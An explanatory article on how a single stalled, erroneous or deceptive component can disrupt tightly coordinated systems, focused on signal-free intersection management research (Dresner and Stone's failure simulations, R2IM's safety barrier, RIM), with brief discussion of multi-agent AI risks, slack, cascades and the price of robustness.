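# How one misbehaving component can disrupt a tightly coordinated AI system

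## What tight coordination, slack and deviation mean

Cars at a junction, robots in a warehouse, generators on a power grid, trading programs in a market and software agents working on one task all have to act around one another. They can coordinate loosely, with plenty of room for mistakes, or tightly, with each member relying on the others to be in the right place at the right moment. Tight coordination usually gets more out of the same road, warehouse or power line, but when one member stops, makes a mistake or cheats, others that did nothing wrong may be harmed.

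A *deviation* is any departure by one component from what the others rely on, whether it results from a fault, an error or an intention. A component can therefore deviate while working as its makers intended. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give an example from simulated driving. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American convention of pulling right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

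### Joint plans and what they do to slack

At an ordinary crossroads, each driver watches the others, guesses what they will do, and leaves a gap in case the guess is wrong. Under a joint plan, nobody has to guess, because a *coordinator* (the program or organisation that computes or enforces the plan) decides in advance who will be where and when. *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (Zhong, Nejad and Lee, 2020) surveys designs for coordinating automated cars this way. The coordinator handles each car's crossing individually, rather than a whole queue at once as a traffic light does, and cars might no longer have to stop at all.

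The gap a cautious driver leaves is a form of *slack*, which is spare time, space, capacity or money that a system does not need when everything goes as planned. Slack often exists by accident, but a *buffer* is slack that somebody has added on purpose to absorb a particular kind of error or failure.

*Breaking Behavioral Uniformity in Traffic Flow* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model of 20 cars on a 201-metre ring road, dense enough for stop-and-go waves to form on their own. One car keeps a longer time gap, B times the normal gap T. The other 19 shorten theirs to (20 − B)/19 of T, which keeps the average at T. With B = 2, each of the 19 shortens its gap by about 5%. The ring has no more slack than before, but one car now has a buffer against the waves.

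Optimization tends to remove accidental slack. Suppose a planner maximizes cars per hour. Every tenth of a second between two cars lowers that number, and nothing in the objective rewards the gap, so the planner shortens it until it reaches an explicit limit. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) contains a general theorem of this kind. If an objective rises with some of the things people care about and leaves out the rest, and the optimization settles at a point, everything left out ends up at the lowest value the problem allows, because the resources behind it have gone to the things the objective includes. This requires a trade-off between the two. On an empty road, a wide gap doesn't reduce the number of cars per hour, so closing it wouldn't improve the plan.

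Optimization can leave very little margin for error, as work outside AI shows. In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) took 90 standard planning problems, many with figures that nobody could know exactly, and solved each in the usual way. They then changed the uncertain figures at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the "optimal" solution broke at least one of its limits by more than 50%. The other 77 stayed under that mark, so optimal solutions are not always this brittle, but nothing in ordinary optimization prevents them from being so.

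### A worked example: cars at a conflict point

Two streams of automated cars cross at one spot, the conflict point. Each car occupies it for 1.0 second, and the coordinator leaves a buffer of b seconds before the next car may enter. With a car in every slot, the crossing handles

cars per hour = 3,600 / (1.0 + b).

A buffer of 0.2 seconds gives 3,000 cars an hour. A buffer of 1.0 second gives 1,800.

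If one car arrives 0.5 seconds late and the next keeps to its schedule, the late car occupies the point from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds instead of from 0 to 1.0. With the 0.2-second buffer, the next car enters at 1.2 seconds and the two collide. With the 1.0-second buffer, it enters at 2.0 seconds, half a second after the point has cleared.

| Buffer | Cars per hour | Result when one car is 0.5 s late | Throughput given up against the 0.2 s plan |
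|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 3,000 | Collision | none |
| 0.5 s | 2,400 | No collision, nothing to spare | 20% |
| 1.0 s | 1,800 | No collision, 0.5 s to spare | 40% |

Three quantities summarize a case like this. *Nominal performance* is how well the system does when every component behaves as planned, which here is 3,000 cars an hour with the thin buffer and 1,800 with the wide one. The *loss after one deviation* is a crash with the thin buffer and nothing with the wide one. The *price of robustness* is the nominal performance given up to withstand a stated deviation.

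The last term comes from robust optimization, the branch of mathematics that plans for a whole range of possible data. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) defines it as the performance that a robust design loses in the nominal scenario. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026), on buying electricity under uncertain prices, writes it as a fraction:

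PoR(Γ) = (Z(Γ) − Z(0)) / Z(0)

Here Z is the cost of the plan and Γ is the amount of uncertainty the plan must withstand, so Z(0) is the cost of a plan that allows for no uncertainty. For throughput, where more is better, the sign is reversed, and the wide buffer reduces throughput by (3,000 − 1,800)/3,000, or 40%.

The loss from adding slack is hard to judge without knowing which deviation the slack is meant to absorb. A 0.5-second buffer is enough for a car that is half a second late, and it brings a 20% loss. Giving up a further 20% protects only against longer delays. Power engineers choose the deviation by convention, using a single-fault rule that specifies the loss of any one component.

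The performance lost by protecting a plan also depends on the setting. If only 1,500 evenly spaced cars an hour turn up, both plans carry all of them, so the wide buffer loses nothing. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on humanitarian logistics, compares a supply network that has good alternative routes, where avoiding the bottleneck adds little time, with one that has a single long detour, where it adds a great deal. It adds that the loss in networks like these is often smaller than planners expect. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) found that the protected solutions to its 90 planning problems were almost as good as the unprotected ones.

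Nominal performance depends on what the planner measures, and a design that does well on cars per hour can do poorly on waiting time. *Cyclic Modulation Control of Multi-Conflict Connected Automated Traffic* (2026) describes crossings where cars pass in groups. Only the leader of each group needs the long gap that crossing traffic requires, and the rest follow at the shorter gap of ordinary driving. Larger groups raise capacity without shortening the gap at the crossing, but the average wait grows in proportion to group size.

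The headway example is arithmetic, but *ETA Coordination at UAM Corridor Merging Points* (Pruekprasert, Nakadai and Nishinari, 2026) reports a simulation of something close to it for air taxis, using conventional scheduling mathematics and no machine learning. Two air corridors merge into one, and an authority approves each vehicle's arrival time at the merge. The widest gaps tested keep vehicles apart at any mix of speeds within the corridor's limits. The thinnest were calculated for half as much random acceleration as the simulation included. Over ten minutes with no disturbance, 107 vehicles got through on thin gaps and 79 on wide ones, a reduction of 26%.

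The researchers then forced every vehicle in two stretches of the corridor to brake hard for part of every ten seconds. One or two seconds of braking caused no collisions on either schedule. Four seconds caused collisions in 29 of 30 runs with thin gaps, and average exits fell to 29. With wide gaps, there were no collisions and exits averaged 78. At five seconds, the wide gaps also failed in a third of the runs.

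In these runs, the thin buffer did not reduce safety up to a certain level of disturbance, but slightly beyond that level it was worse than the wide buffer on both safety and throughput. Because many vehicles braked at once, the figures do not show how far the effects of a single misbehaving vehicle could spread.

### Where a fault lies and what form it takes

A fault can be in one agent, in the coordinator, or in a component that many agents share, such as a radio network, a map or an AI model. Any of these may stop working, act wrongly or deceive. Each combination of location and behavior can occur at the crossing.

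| | Stops | Acts wrongly | Deceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | A car stalls on the conflict point | A car arrives half a second late | A car reports a false position to get an earlier slot |
| **The coordinator** | The scheduling program goes silent | The program gives two cars the same slot | An intruder in control of the program tells two cars that the way is clear |
| **A shared component** | The radio network fails | An update slows the clock in every car of one make | A forged satellite signal shifts the position that many cars compute |

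A buffer that works for one cell of this table may be useless for another. A 1.0-second gap absorbs any delay of up to 1.0 second. But a stalled car blocks the conflict point until somebody moves it, and no practical gap is long enough, so the other cars have to find out and stop. Deception also defeats the gap, because the coordinator places it around the arrival time that a car reports, and a false report puts it in the wrong place. An independent camera could expose the false report, but it would not move a stalled car.

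Spare capacity has limits. A tenth warehouse robot can take over from one of nine that breaks down, but it can't make up for one that keeps delivering the wrong parcels until somebody works out which robot is at fault. Hammond and colleagues point out that a failed component can be hard to detect or locate in systems of many agents. The spare will also fail with the others if all ten robots run the same faulty software.

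That last case is a *shared-component failure*, in which a fault in something many agents depend on makes them fail together. AI makes it more pressing because so many products draw on a few foundation models, large models that developers train once and adapt to many uses. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) observes that this reuse is the source of both efficiency and risk. Developers save the cost of training a new model, but a small defect in the existing one spreads everywhere they deploy it.

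Each component needs a *fallback*, which is what it does on its own when the plan or the coordinator fails. An obvious fallback for a vehicle is to brake when it comes too close to the one ahead. Pruekprasert and colleagues tested their corridor with only that rule and no schedule, letting vehicles in as soon as there was room. Every run ended in a collision, even without any disturbance, and only about five to seven vehicles got through. They describe this as a deliberately simple baseline, and real aircraft may carry better sensors. Still, a rule that works well in light traffic can fail at the densities a coordinator makes possible, and a fallback would have to start at those densities.

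### Tight coupling and cascades

In a *tightly coupled* system, one component's behaviour affects others quickly, with little slack between them. The sociologist Charles Perrow made tight coupling one of the two main ideas in his well-known 1984 theory of accidents.

Suppose now that cars at the crossing can always brake in time, so that lateness causes waiting but no crash. One car stalls for ten seconds. With 0.2-second buffers, the next car waits 9.8 seconds and the one after it 9.6, because each gap absorbs 0.2 seconds of the delay. In all, 49 cars wait, for a total of 245 seconds. With 1.0-second buffers, nine cars wait, for a total of 45 seconds. The same fault delays more than five times as many cars in the more tightly coupled plan.

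A *cascade* is a chain in which each failure causes the next. The queue of waiting cars is a mild cascade that dies out. Others can sustain themselves, as when a power cut takes down internet connections and their loss causes further power cuts, an example Kolt and colleagues describe. A shared-component failure may look similar from outside, because many members go down within a short time, but the cause is one common fault rather than each other's failures. Firmer separation between neighbours can therefore halt a cascade, but it does little when a hundred agents share the same defect. Variety among the agents would help more in that case.

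### Systems with no plan

A stock market has no joint plan, and neither do many teams of AI agents, in which each agent reads what the others have written and responds. A deviation can still hurt these systems because their members rely on one another. A trader relies on others being willing to buy, and an agent that writes a report relies on the search results another agent passed along. Tight coupling can speed up the damage, and a cascade can follow.

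A system without a coordinator has one fewer place where a fault can occur. It also has no one who can see the whole system and is responsible for halting it, unless an exchange or a regulator fills that role. Nominal performance is harder to define because there is no plan to compare against. The closest substitute is to compare the same market or team with and without a rule that slows it down.

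Slack in such systems often consists of time to respond. Hammond and colleagues cite the 2010 flash crash in the American stock market, in which trading programs entered a feedback loop as each one's output became part of the others' input. Competition pushes firms towards programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them, which leaves those people less time to step in.

### The concern as researchers state it for AI

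*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Cooperative AI Foundation, February 2025) is a broad catalogue of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. Its central point about networks is that a system may work as intended when tested alone and still contribute to serious harm across the network. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound across many, and certain network structures may spread both accidental errors and those caused by malicious agents.

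In a small experiment in the catalogue, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each round whether the model could still answer factual questions from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This case is at the edge of the subject because the errors compounded across the rewrites, and a search for one misbehaving component would have found none.

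They say less about efficiency as a cause. Their closest remark is that many social processes work only because the number of people, and how much each can do, is limited. Those limits are slack in the sense used here, though nobody designed them as a buffer. Cheap, fast agents could remove that slack without anyone deciding to remove a safeguard. They recommend that safety-critical systems "fail gracefully and gradually", and that developers and regulators record which models and services many others depend on.

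The catalogue describes mechanisms and gives examples, but it does not estimate how likely each mechanism is. According to the catalogue, written in early 2025, most of the risks had not yet emerged, and the multi-agent systems then in use were few and often tightly controlled, as in automated warehouses. It also describes how a group can be more robust than a single agent. For example, a company may deploy several agents so that the others can finish the job if one fails.

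## What happens when one car stalls at a signal-free intersection

In *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, Dresner and Stone (2008) simulated an intersection they had designed for driverless cars, with no traffic lights and very small gaps between cars. They made one car stop dead inside it and counted how many others crashed. They knew of no earlier study of how such a system would affect safety. Their experiment raised the question of whether a system that gains efficiency from small margins turns an ordinary breakdown into a disaster, which later work on the subject also has to answer. The results describe how the design behaves under a simulator's rules, since no real cars took part.

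### How the reservation system works

A program called the intersection manager coordinates the cars. Each car's own driving program must get the manager's permission to cross. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes the procedure in detail.

1. An approaching car sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, the direction in which it wants to leave, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
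2. The manager treats the intersection as a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them in small time steps, noting which tiles the car would occupy at each step.
3. If another car has already reserved one of those tiles for the same moment, the path fails. The manager tries one path on which the car accelerates to full speed and one on which it holds a steady speed, and rejects the request if both fail.
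4. If a path is free, the manager reserves its tiles and sends a confirmation, which also tells the car how to accelerate while it crosses.
5. A rejected car slows down, waits up to half a second and asks again. It may not enter the intersection without a reservation under any circumstances.

The last rule makes the system safe against lost messages. A car that never receives a confirmation stays out of the intersection, so a radio failure delays the car but does not cause a collision. A car that can't keep its reservation cancels it and makes a new request.

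The manager handles requests in the order they arrive. Many later designs built on this first-come, first-served rule, according to *LIDSA* (2026), a recent proposal for a different kind of signal-free crossing. *A Survey on Intersection Management of Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Khayatian, Mehrabian and colleagues, 2020) reports that the manager in many newer systems assigns each car a time instead of accepting or rejecting one the car proposes. This avoids repeated requests and can raise throughput.

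The reservation system has buffers. The manager keeps each tile free for a short time before and after a car is due, and adds a small fixed margin around the car in case it drifts sideways. The time buffer is longer where cars leave the intersection, because they need an ordinary following distance on the road beyond. Dresner and Stone considered using that longer buffer, about one second, on every tile, but decided against it because it would have ruled out the "close calls" that make the system efficient.

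Those close calls greatly reduced delays. In a simplified test with one lane in each direction, researchers raised the traffic until it overwhelmed every traffic-light timing they tried. At that level, a reservation system with just four tiles added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip.

A car at a signal-free intersection would keep sensing other vehicles that seemed about to hit it. If it braked for each one, it would miss its reserved time and the plan would fail. Dresner and Stone therefore programmed approaching cars to ignore any vehicle they sensed inside the intersection. The plan removes most of the gap between cars, and each car's own collision avoidance, where their paths cross.

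### The 2008 failure experiment

To cause a breakdown, Dresner and Stone had the simulator choose a random point inside the intersection and draw two lines through it, one in each direction of travel. The first car to cross either line stopped instantly and stayed there. Any car that touched a stopped car also stopped and counted as crashed. The simulation continued for 60 seconds, and they averaged the results of many runs.

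They reported results for intersections with three and six lanes in each of the four directions. In the runs with only driverless cars, an average of five cars a second arrived at the smaller intersection and ten at the larger one. Both rates were near the most the manager could handle. The researchers wanted traffic to flow smoothly but also wanted the intersection full, so that a failure would do as much damage as possible.

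The researchers compared three responses to a crash. With the safety measures off, the manager kept granting reservations as usual. In a second set of runs, it rejected all new requests as soon as a car crashed, but cars that already had reservations could still use them. In the remaining runs, it also broadcast a warning, and the researchers varied the share of cars that received it. A warned car stayed out of the intersection if it could stop in time, even if it had a reservation. A warned car already inside switched its collision avoidance back on.

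The table gives the average number of crashed cars, including the one that the researchers stopped on purpose.

| Response to the breakdown | 3 lanes, all driverless | 6 lanes, all driverless | 3 lanes, 5% human drivers | 6 lanes, 5% human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| No new reservations | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| No new reservations, 60% of cars warned | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
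| No new reservations, all cars warned | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

With no response to the stalled car, other cars kept driving in until wrecks filled the intersection and stuck out into the approach lanes. The smaller intersection was full after about 50 seconds. At the larger one, cars were still colliding when the simulation ended, so the count of 91 is not final.

When the only change was that the manager stopped granting reservations, about two other cars crashed after the stall instead of 90. Nearly all of the other 88 must therefore have received their reservations after the breakdown. The manager sent them into a blocked intersection, and they were programmed to ignore the wreck ahead. Small gaps alone don't explain the size of the pile-up, but they contributed indirectly because they were the reason for making the cars ignore what they sensed.

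The warning helped the cars that were already close. When every car received it, the stalled car was the only one to crash in 60% of incidents at the larger intersection and 75% at the smaller one. The warning also made the remaining crashes less violent. The researchers roughly measured damage by adding up the squares of the speeds at which cars collided. Ending new reservations reduced this total by a factor of more than 25, and warning every car halved it again. The warning took effect almost at once, while ending reservations made no difference for roughly the first three seconds, because the cars due to arrive in that time already had theirs.

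The lower wreck counts in the runs with human drivers are no evidence that a few human drivers would limit a pile-up. In those runs, the human-driven cars followed traffic lights, and the manager kept driverless cars out of any path with a green light. Dresner and Stone attribute the lower counts to these wider allowances and to the human drivers, who did not drive in regardless of what was ahead. But those runs also had only a third of the traffic, because the intersection can't handle as much with people driving. About 200 cars would have arrived at the six-lane intersection in a minute, compared with 600 in the all-driverless runs. The 49 wrecks with human drivers therefore equal about a quarter of the arrivals, and the 91 wrecks without them about 15%. Comparing these shares isn't fair either, because an intersection has room for only so many wrecks.

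### Why ordering every car to stop makes things worse

Dresner and Stone first considered having every warned car brake to a halt, but soon concluded that this would be less safe, because cars that would have cleared the intersection would stop inside it, where others could hit them. Stopping every car would do the most harm when the broken-down car was at the edge, where few others were likely to reach it. After one car stalls, the other cars' reserved paths still don't conflict with one another, and most of those cars are safest if they keep going. In the simulation, a warned car inside the intersection therefore braked only when it detected an imminent collision.

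This still leaves the cars that are heading for the wreck and are too close to stop. *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections* (Au, Fok and colleagues, including Stone, 2012) states that the system "is not fail-safe". In its example, one of four cars loses power in the middle of the intersection. If the other three all brake, their momentum carries them into a collision. If the car heading for the wreck swerves right and the other two drive on, all three escape. However, the swerving car needs accurate information about what the others will do. If it wrongly predicts that one of them will turn, it may swerve the other way and hit that car. If there were a slow vehicle on its right, the swerving car would have no way to escape.

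Au and colleagues see no obvious way to prevent every such collision unless the manager admits one car at a time, which would lose most of the efficiency. They propose reserving room for an escape before a car enters, one of several designs for surviving a rogue vehicle.

### Would the intersection still be safer overall?

Dresner and Stone argue that fewer cars would crash overall under their system, even though each breakdown could involve more cars than an accident does today. They assume that a present-day accident involves only one car, which undercounts the cars that crash today. For their own system, they use the worst result with the intersection manager responding, 3.23 cars per incident. At that rate, the total number of crashed cars falls if incidents become about 70% less frequent, since 1 − 1/3.23 = 0.69.

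They expect a much larger drop than that. A 2002 report for the US Federal Highway Administration blamed driver error for over 95% of accidents, and vehicle faults and road problems for about 2% each. If computers eliminate driver error and 5% of accidents remain, the number of crashed cars, as a fraction of today's, is

0.05 × 3.23 = 0.16.

That matches their estimate of a reduction of more than 80%.

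By the same calculation, with 5% of accidents remaining, an average of 20 cars per incident would match today's total number of crashed cars. When the manager did not respond, the averages were 28 cars at the three-lane intersection and 91 at the six-lane one, so 1.4 and 4.5 times as many cars would crash as today. But at six lanes, the manager could miss up to 19% of breakdowns entirely and the total would still be below today's.

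In the main experiment, each simulated car that crashed reported it to the manager instantly. Dresner and Stone suggest a transmitter triggered like an airbag. A car that loses power without crashing would not trigger it, and an electrical fault might also disable the car's radio. Roadside cameras could detect the car, but more slowly. The manager could also check whether a car has reported finishing its crossing, but that report is optional, and its absence becomes apparent only after some time.

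In other simulations, the manager found out one, three or five seconds late. Each second of delay did about as much harm as having another 20% of cars miss the warning. With a five-second delay, only around three cars crashed, about the same as when no car received the warning, so a delay of a few seconds is tolerable. With longer delays, the number of crashed cars rises much as it does with no response at all, which is by about 1.5 cars a second at the six-lane intersection, averaged over the minute.

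The simulation also tested only one kind of breakdown, in which cars stopped on the spot. Real cars skid, spin and push one another along. Stopping on the spot is harsher than reality in one respect, because a car that coasts to a halt gives the one behind it more time. But a car with a jammed accelerator or locked steering could cut across paths that a stalled car would never reach. Dresner and Stone list both faults, along with blowouts and failed brakes, as cases still to be tested. Their overall comparison also counts cars rather than injuries, so a scraped bumper counts as much as a fatal crash.

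The weakest assumption is about what causes accidents. Vehicle and road faults cause few accidents today partly because human traffic has wide safety margins, as the two researchers point out. A car that brakes a little late or slides a little on a wet road usually hits nothing. With much smaller gaps, the same fault could cause a crash, so there is no reason to expect the 5% figure to hold.

That figure also leaves out software errors, although Dresner and Stone name them as a possible cause of collisions between driverless cars. Some software errors would not overturn their argument. At 3.23 cars per incident, the advantage would disappear only if incidents reached 31% of today's number, about six times what they assume. A software bug shared by many cars is harder to account for, because the experiment stalled one car at a time and does not show how many would crash if ten failed together.

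The researchers also did not simulate the same breakdown at a traffic light, so the claim that the system is safer than today's roads rests on accident statistics and an assumption of one car per accident. The case for closing the intersection quickly is much stronger, because the simulated cases are directly comparable and the difference between them is enormous. The researchers acknowledge that the system would need extensive tests with real vehicles before any deployment.

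### Signal-free intersections in 2026

Those tests have not progressed far. No intersection of this kind appears to be in regular service on public roads in 2026, although a small local trial could easily have gone unreported in the research literature. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but they use the same traffic lights as everyone else. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that researchers have evaluated roadside systems for managing intersections mainly in simulation.

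The nearest thing to public use is an experiment in Ulm-Lehr, Germany, reported in *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (Klimke, Mertens and colleagues, 2024). Three prototype automated cars, with safety drivers on board, drove through a junction without traffic lights in ordinary traffic. A central server directed the car with right of way to let the other two go first. In 32 coordinated runs, those two typically saved about seven seconds each, and the car that gave way rarely lost more than two.

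Unlike the cars in the 2008 design, each of these cars planned its own movements and checked whether it could safely carry out the server's requests. In simulation, one of the server's two planning programs still increased the share of runs in which a car entered a shared space less than a second after another had left it. Klimke and colleagues explain that this program treated a gap of zero seconds as safe enough, and say they will consider a larger gap in future work.

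In *Communication-free Distributed Control Algorithm for autonomous vehicles at intersections*, Soltani, Levinson and Ramezani (2025) propose removing the central manager, which they point out can be a single point of failure. Each car instead relies on its own sensors and a shared set of priority rules, without radio messages. The design achieved higher throughput than traffic lights that adjust to demand, but only in simulations that assumed every car strictly followed the rules. A car that broke them would be the kind of deviation Dresner and Stone studied, though the cars around it would at least be using their sensors.

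Physical tests of the reservation idea remain small. In *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars*, Farina, Todisco and colleagues (2026) write that even advanced field trials have typically involved two or three vehicles and a single crossing. Their own test used four cars at one-tenth scale on a figure-eight track about 11 metres long, with a laptop as the manager. The cars travelled at up to one metre per second and ran for more than an hour without a collision.

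Under the algorithm, cars are meant to return to ordinary right-of-way rules when coordination fails. Farina and colleagues have not yet built that fallback, so for now every car stops. This seldom happened in their long test runs, but when it did, a flat battery in one car had usually brought the whole track to a standstill. Stopping all the cars is harmless at such low speeds.

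## How an intersection can survive one rogue vehicle

Dresner and Stone closed the intersection after a breakdown, but this could not help a car that was already too close to the wreck to stop. To protect that car as well, the intersection manager in *R2IM* (Khayatian, Dedinsky and colleagues, 2020) spaces crossings widely enough that a car that can no longer stop should always find the intersection clear. Khayatian's doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University, *Safe and Robust Cooperative Algorithm for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), gives the full proof and the test results.

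### Detecting a rogue vehicle

Under R2IM, a car is *rogue* once it strays from its expected position by more than a preset threshold, whatever the reason. Its accelerator might jam, it might stall halfway across, or it might signal a right turn and then drive straight on.

The manager detects rogue cars using cameras at the intersection rather than the cars' own reports. An image-recognition program estimates where each car is, and the manager compares that with the plan. If a car lies about its position, the cameras soon show that it isn't where its report implies. A car that arrives without contacting the manager also counts as rogue.

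The manager broadcasts at short, regular intervals whether there is an emergency. If there is one, cars brake if they can stop before the intersection and otherwise continue as planned. The manager rejects all new requests until the rogue car has gone. If a car receives no broadcast within a set time, it brakes as it would in an emergency, so a failed radio link leads to a stop rather than a crash.

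Carrying on is only safe if nothing is in the way. The schedule has to ensure that in advance.

### The safety barrier

The *point of no return* is the last place from which a car can brake fully and still stop short of the intersection. Its distance from the edge of the intersection is

d = v² / (2a) + L/2,

where v is the car's speed, a is how hard it can brake and L is its length. Half the length comes in because the car's position refers to its centre.

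The *critical time window* runs from the moment the car passes that point until it has left the intersection. At a constant speed it lasts

t = (d + w + L/2) / v,

where w is the distance across. The *safety barrier* is the farthest another car could travel in that time at the road's speed limit, V:

B = V × t.

In this example, a 5-metre car travels at the speed limit of 15 metres per second (54 km/h), can brake at 6 m/s² and goes straight across two 3.5-metre lanes.

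- Point of no return: 225/12 + 2.5 = 21.25 metres.
- Critical time window: (21.25 + 7 + 2.5)/15 = 2.05 seconds.
- Safety barrier: 15 × 2.05 = 30.75 metres.

A left turn takes the car along a curve of about 16.5 metres, and the barrier grows to about 40 metres even at the same speed.

The manager then applies two rules to each new car. First, the new car must still be outside the barrier when the car ahead of it in the schedule passes its point of no return. If the new car then goes rogue and races for the intersection, it can't get there before the car ahead has left. Second, the new car must still have room to stop when the car ahead leaves the intersection, so it can brake in time if the car ahead stalls on the way across.

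These figures assume that the other cars react instantly when a car goes rogue. In practice they respond after a delay, and the manager has to allow for the longest one. The delay enters the calculation twice, because the other cars need an earlier point of no return and the rogue car keeps moving in the meantime. In this example, each tenth of a second of delay lengthens the barrier by 3 metres.

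| Reaction delay | Point of no return | Critical time window | Safety barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.25 m | 2.05 s | 30.75 m |
| 0.1 s | 22.75 m | 2.15 s | 33.75 m |
| 0.5 s | 28.75 m | 2.55 s | 45.75 m |

Part of the delay is the manager's computing time. Khayatian tried searching for arrival times on finer and finer grids, but chose a coarse one. The finest search took 2.8 seconds instead of 0.13 and shortened the average trip from 65.4 seconds to 64.9, but in the worked example the extra computing time would add about 80 metres to the barrier.

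### What the proof covers

Khayatian and colleagues prove that no collision can happen inside the intersection if at most one car is rogue at a time. The guarantee does not cover the approach roads, because no schedule can stop a rogue car there from swerving into the oncoming lane. The proof also assumes that the approach roads are straight and that the rogue car stays within the road.

A less obvious condition is that the rogue car keeps to the speed limit, because the barrier is calculated from that limit. In the example, a car doing 20 metres per second would cover 41 metres in the critical window, not 31. A jammed accelerator could easily push a car over the limit, although a manager could allow for this by assuming a higher speed and using a longer barrier. Arizona State University's *Smart transportation systems need to reckon with rogues*, a news article about the work, leaves out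 these conditions and describes an accident as impossible even if a car goes rogue at any moment.

Neither the proof nor the tests cover two rogue cars at once. Such cars could certainly hit each other. If one stalls in the intersection and the next has no brakes, the stopping distance in the schedule won't prevent a crash. Working cars might still be safe, because the two rules separate each of them from the cars before and after it, but Khayatian does not try to prove this.

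In the physical tests, two one-tenth-scale model cars approached a crossing, and the second suddenly accelerated. Khayatian repeated the test, starting the acceleration a tenth of a second later each time, to find the worst moment for the fault. The distance between the cars never fell below half a metre, a little less than the length of a model car. In a simulation with full-size cars, it stayed above 10 metres.

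A longer simulation covered 20 hours of traffic, with 500 faults at random moments. Of these, 110 could have caused an accident, and none did. This is good evidence that the program does what the proof requires, but weaker evidence about real roads, because every fault was either a sudden acceleration or a sudden stop, and the design already covers both. Traffic also recovered after each emergency, but in the recovery test the stalled car disappeared after ten seconds, and towing a real one would take longer.

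### How much traffic R2IM gives up

R2IM comes close to admitting one car at a time, the inefficient remedy that Au and colleagues wanted to avoid. Its rules make no exception for two cars whose paths never meet, which is understandable because a rogue car may not take the path it announced.

The dissertation compares R2IM's throughput with that of RIM, the same laboratory's earlier design, which had no protection against rogue cars. R2IM always let fewer cars through. Khayatian shows the difference only as curves on a graph and gives no percentage.

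By a rough estimate from the worked example, protection against a rogue car reduces the maximum number of cars that can cross by just over half. If every car drives straight across at 15 metres per second, the second rule keeps them at least 2.05 seconds apart, so at most 1,756 cars an hour can cross. Each car occupies the intersection for 0.8 seconds. The other 1.25 seconds are buffer, the time a car takes to travel its braking distance of 18.75 metres at that speed. With a buffer of 0.2 seconds instead, 3,600 cars an hour could cross one after another. The reduction would be larger compared with a system that also lets cars on separate paths cross together.

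Driving faster doesn't recover the loss, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. In this example the best speed is 12 metres per second, which allows 1,800 cars an hour. At 20 metres per second, the figure drops to about 1,590.

Khayatian also simulated an ordinary traffic light, with 25 seconds of green in each minute. R2IM did better when 36 to 180 cars an hour arrived in each lane, but the light did better at higher flows, up to the tested maximum of 576. This is an awkward result for a system originally meant to replace traffic lights at busy junctions, and a light that adapts to demand would presumably be even harder to beat. Khayatian argues that R2IM prevents accidents that a traffic light can't, and that giving up performance for safety is reasonable even though rogue vehicles are rare.

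### Replacing buffers with better control

Much of the buffer in other designs covers ordinary errors rather than breakdowns. For example, a car may accelerate a little more slowly than the manager calculated, or a headwind may slow it down. *RIM* (Khayatian, Mehrabian and Shrivastava, 2018) describes a way to remove most of that error.

Under Crossroads, the scheme that RIM builds on, the manager gives each car a speed to hold. If a gust briefly slows the car, it returns to the right speed but never makes up the lost distance. Under RIM, the manager instead gives the car an arrival time and an arrival speed. The car calculates a smooth trajectory from its current position, minimizing total squared acceleration, and keeps correcting its motion to follow it. After a gust, it speeds up until it has made up the lost distance. A slow radio reply is also harmless, up to a limit, because the arrival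 time stays the same and the car only has to follow a less smooth trajectory to meet it.

In tests on model cars, RIM reduced the average position error at the intersection 18-fold, even though each car's controller settings were off by up to 10% and its motor was under a constant disturbance. Without RIM, a safe schedule would have needed an extra buffer of up to 3.2 car lengths.

In the researchers' simulation, removing that buffer raised throughput by at most 5% with one lane per road and 8% with three, although they write that such a large buffer greatly reduces throughput. RIM's throughput was 2.7 times that of Crossroads on average, but that gain comes mainly from turning cars. Under Crossroads, a car that is about to turn has to approach at its slow turning speed, which holds up every car behind it.

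Liu, Nicolai-Scanio and colleagues (2020), in *Latency-Robust Control of High-Speed Signal-Free Intersections*, asked how much capacity an intersection loses because messages take time to arrive. They derived a minimum capacity, F, for the case where cars from two roads take turns and all of them can meet the safety conditions:

F ≥ v / (2ε(θ + δ) + hv).

Here v is the maximum speed, θ is the communication delay, δ is the interval between instructions, h is the smallest time gap allowed between cars, and ε is how far a car's actual speed may differ from its instructed speed. Dividing by v shows that each car takes up h seconds, plus 2ε(θ + δ)/v to allow for uncertainty about its position.

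Liu and colleagues give no numerical results, so the figures here are illustrative. With a speed of 15 metres per second, a gap of 1 second, instructions every 0.5 seconds, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a speed error of up to 1 metre per second, the allowance is 0.08 seconds and the capacity is at least 3,333 cars an hour. Eliminating the delay would raise that to 3,375, while halving the speed error would raise it to 3,462. Delay matters in this formula only because it is multiplied by the speed error, so it would not reduce capacity if cars held their speed perfectly.

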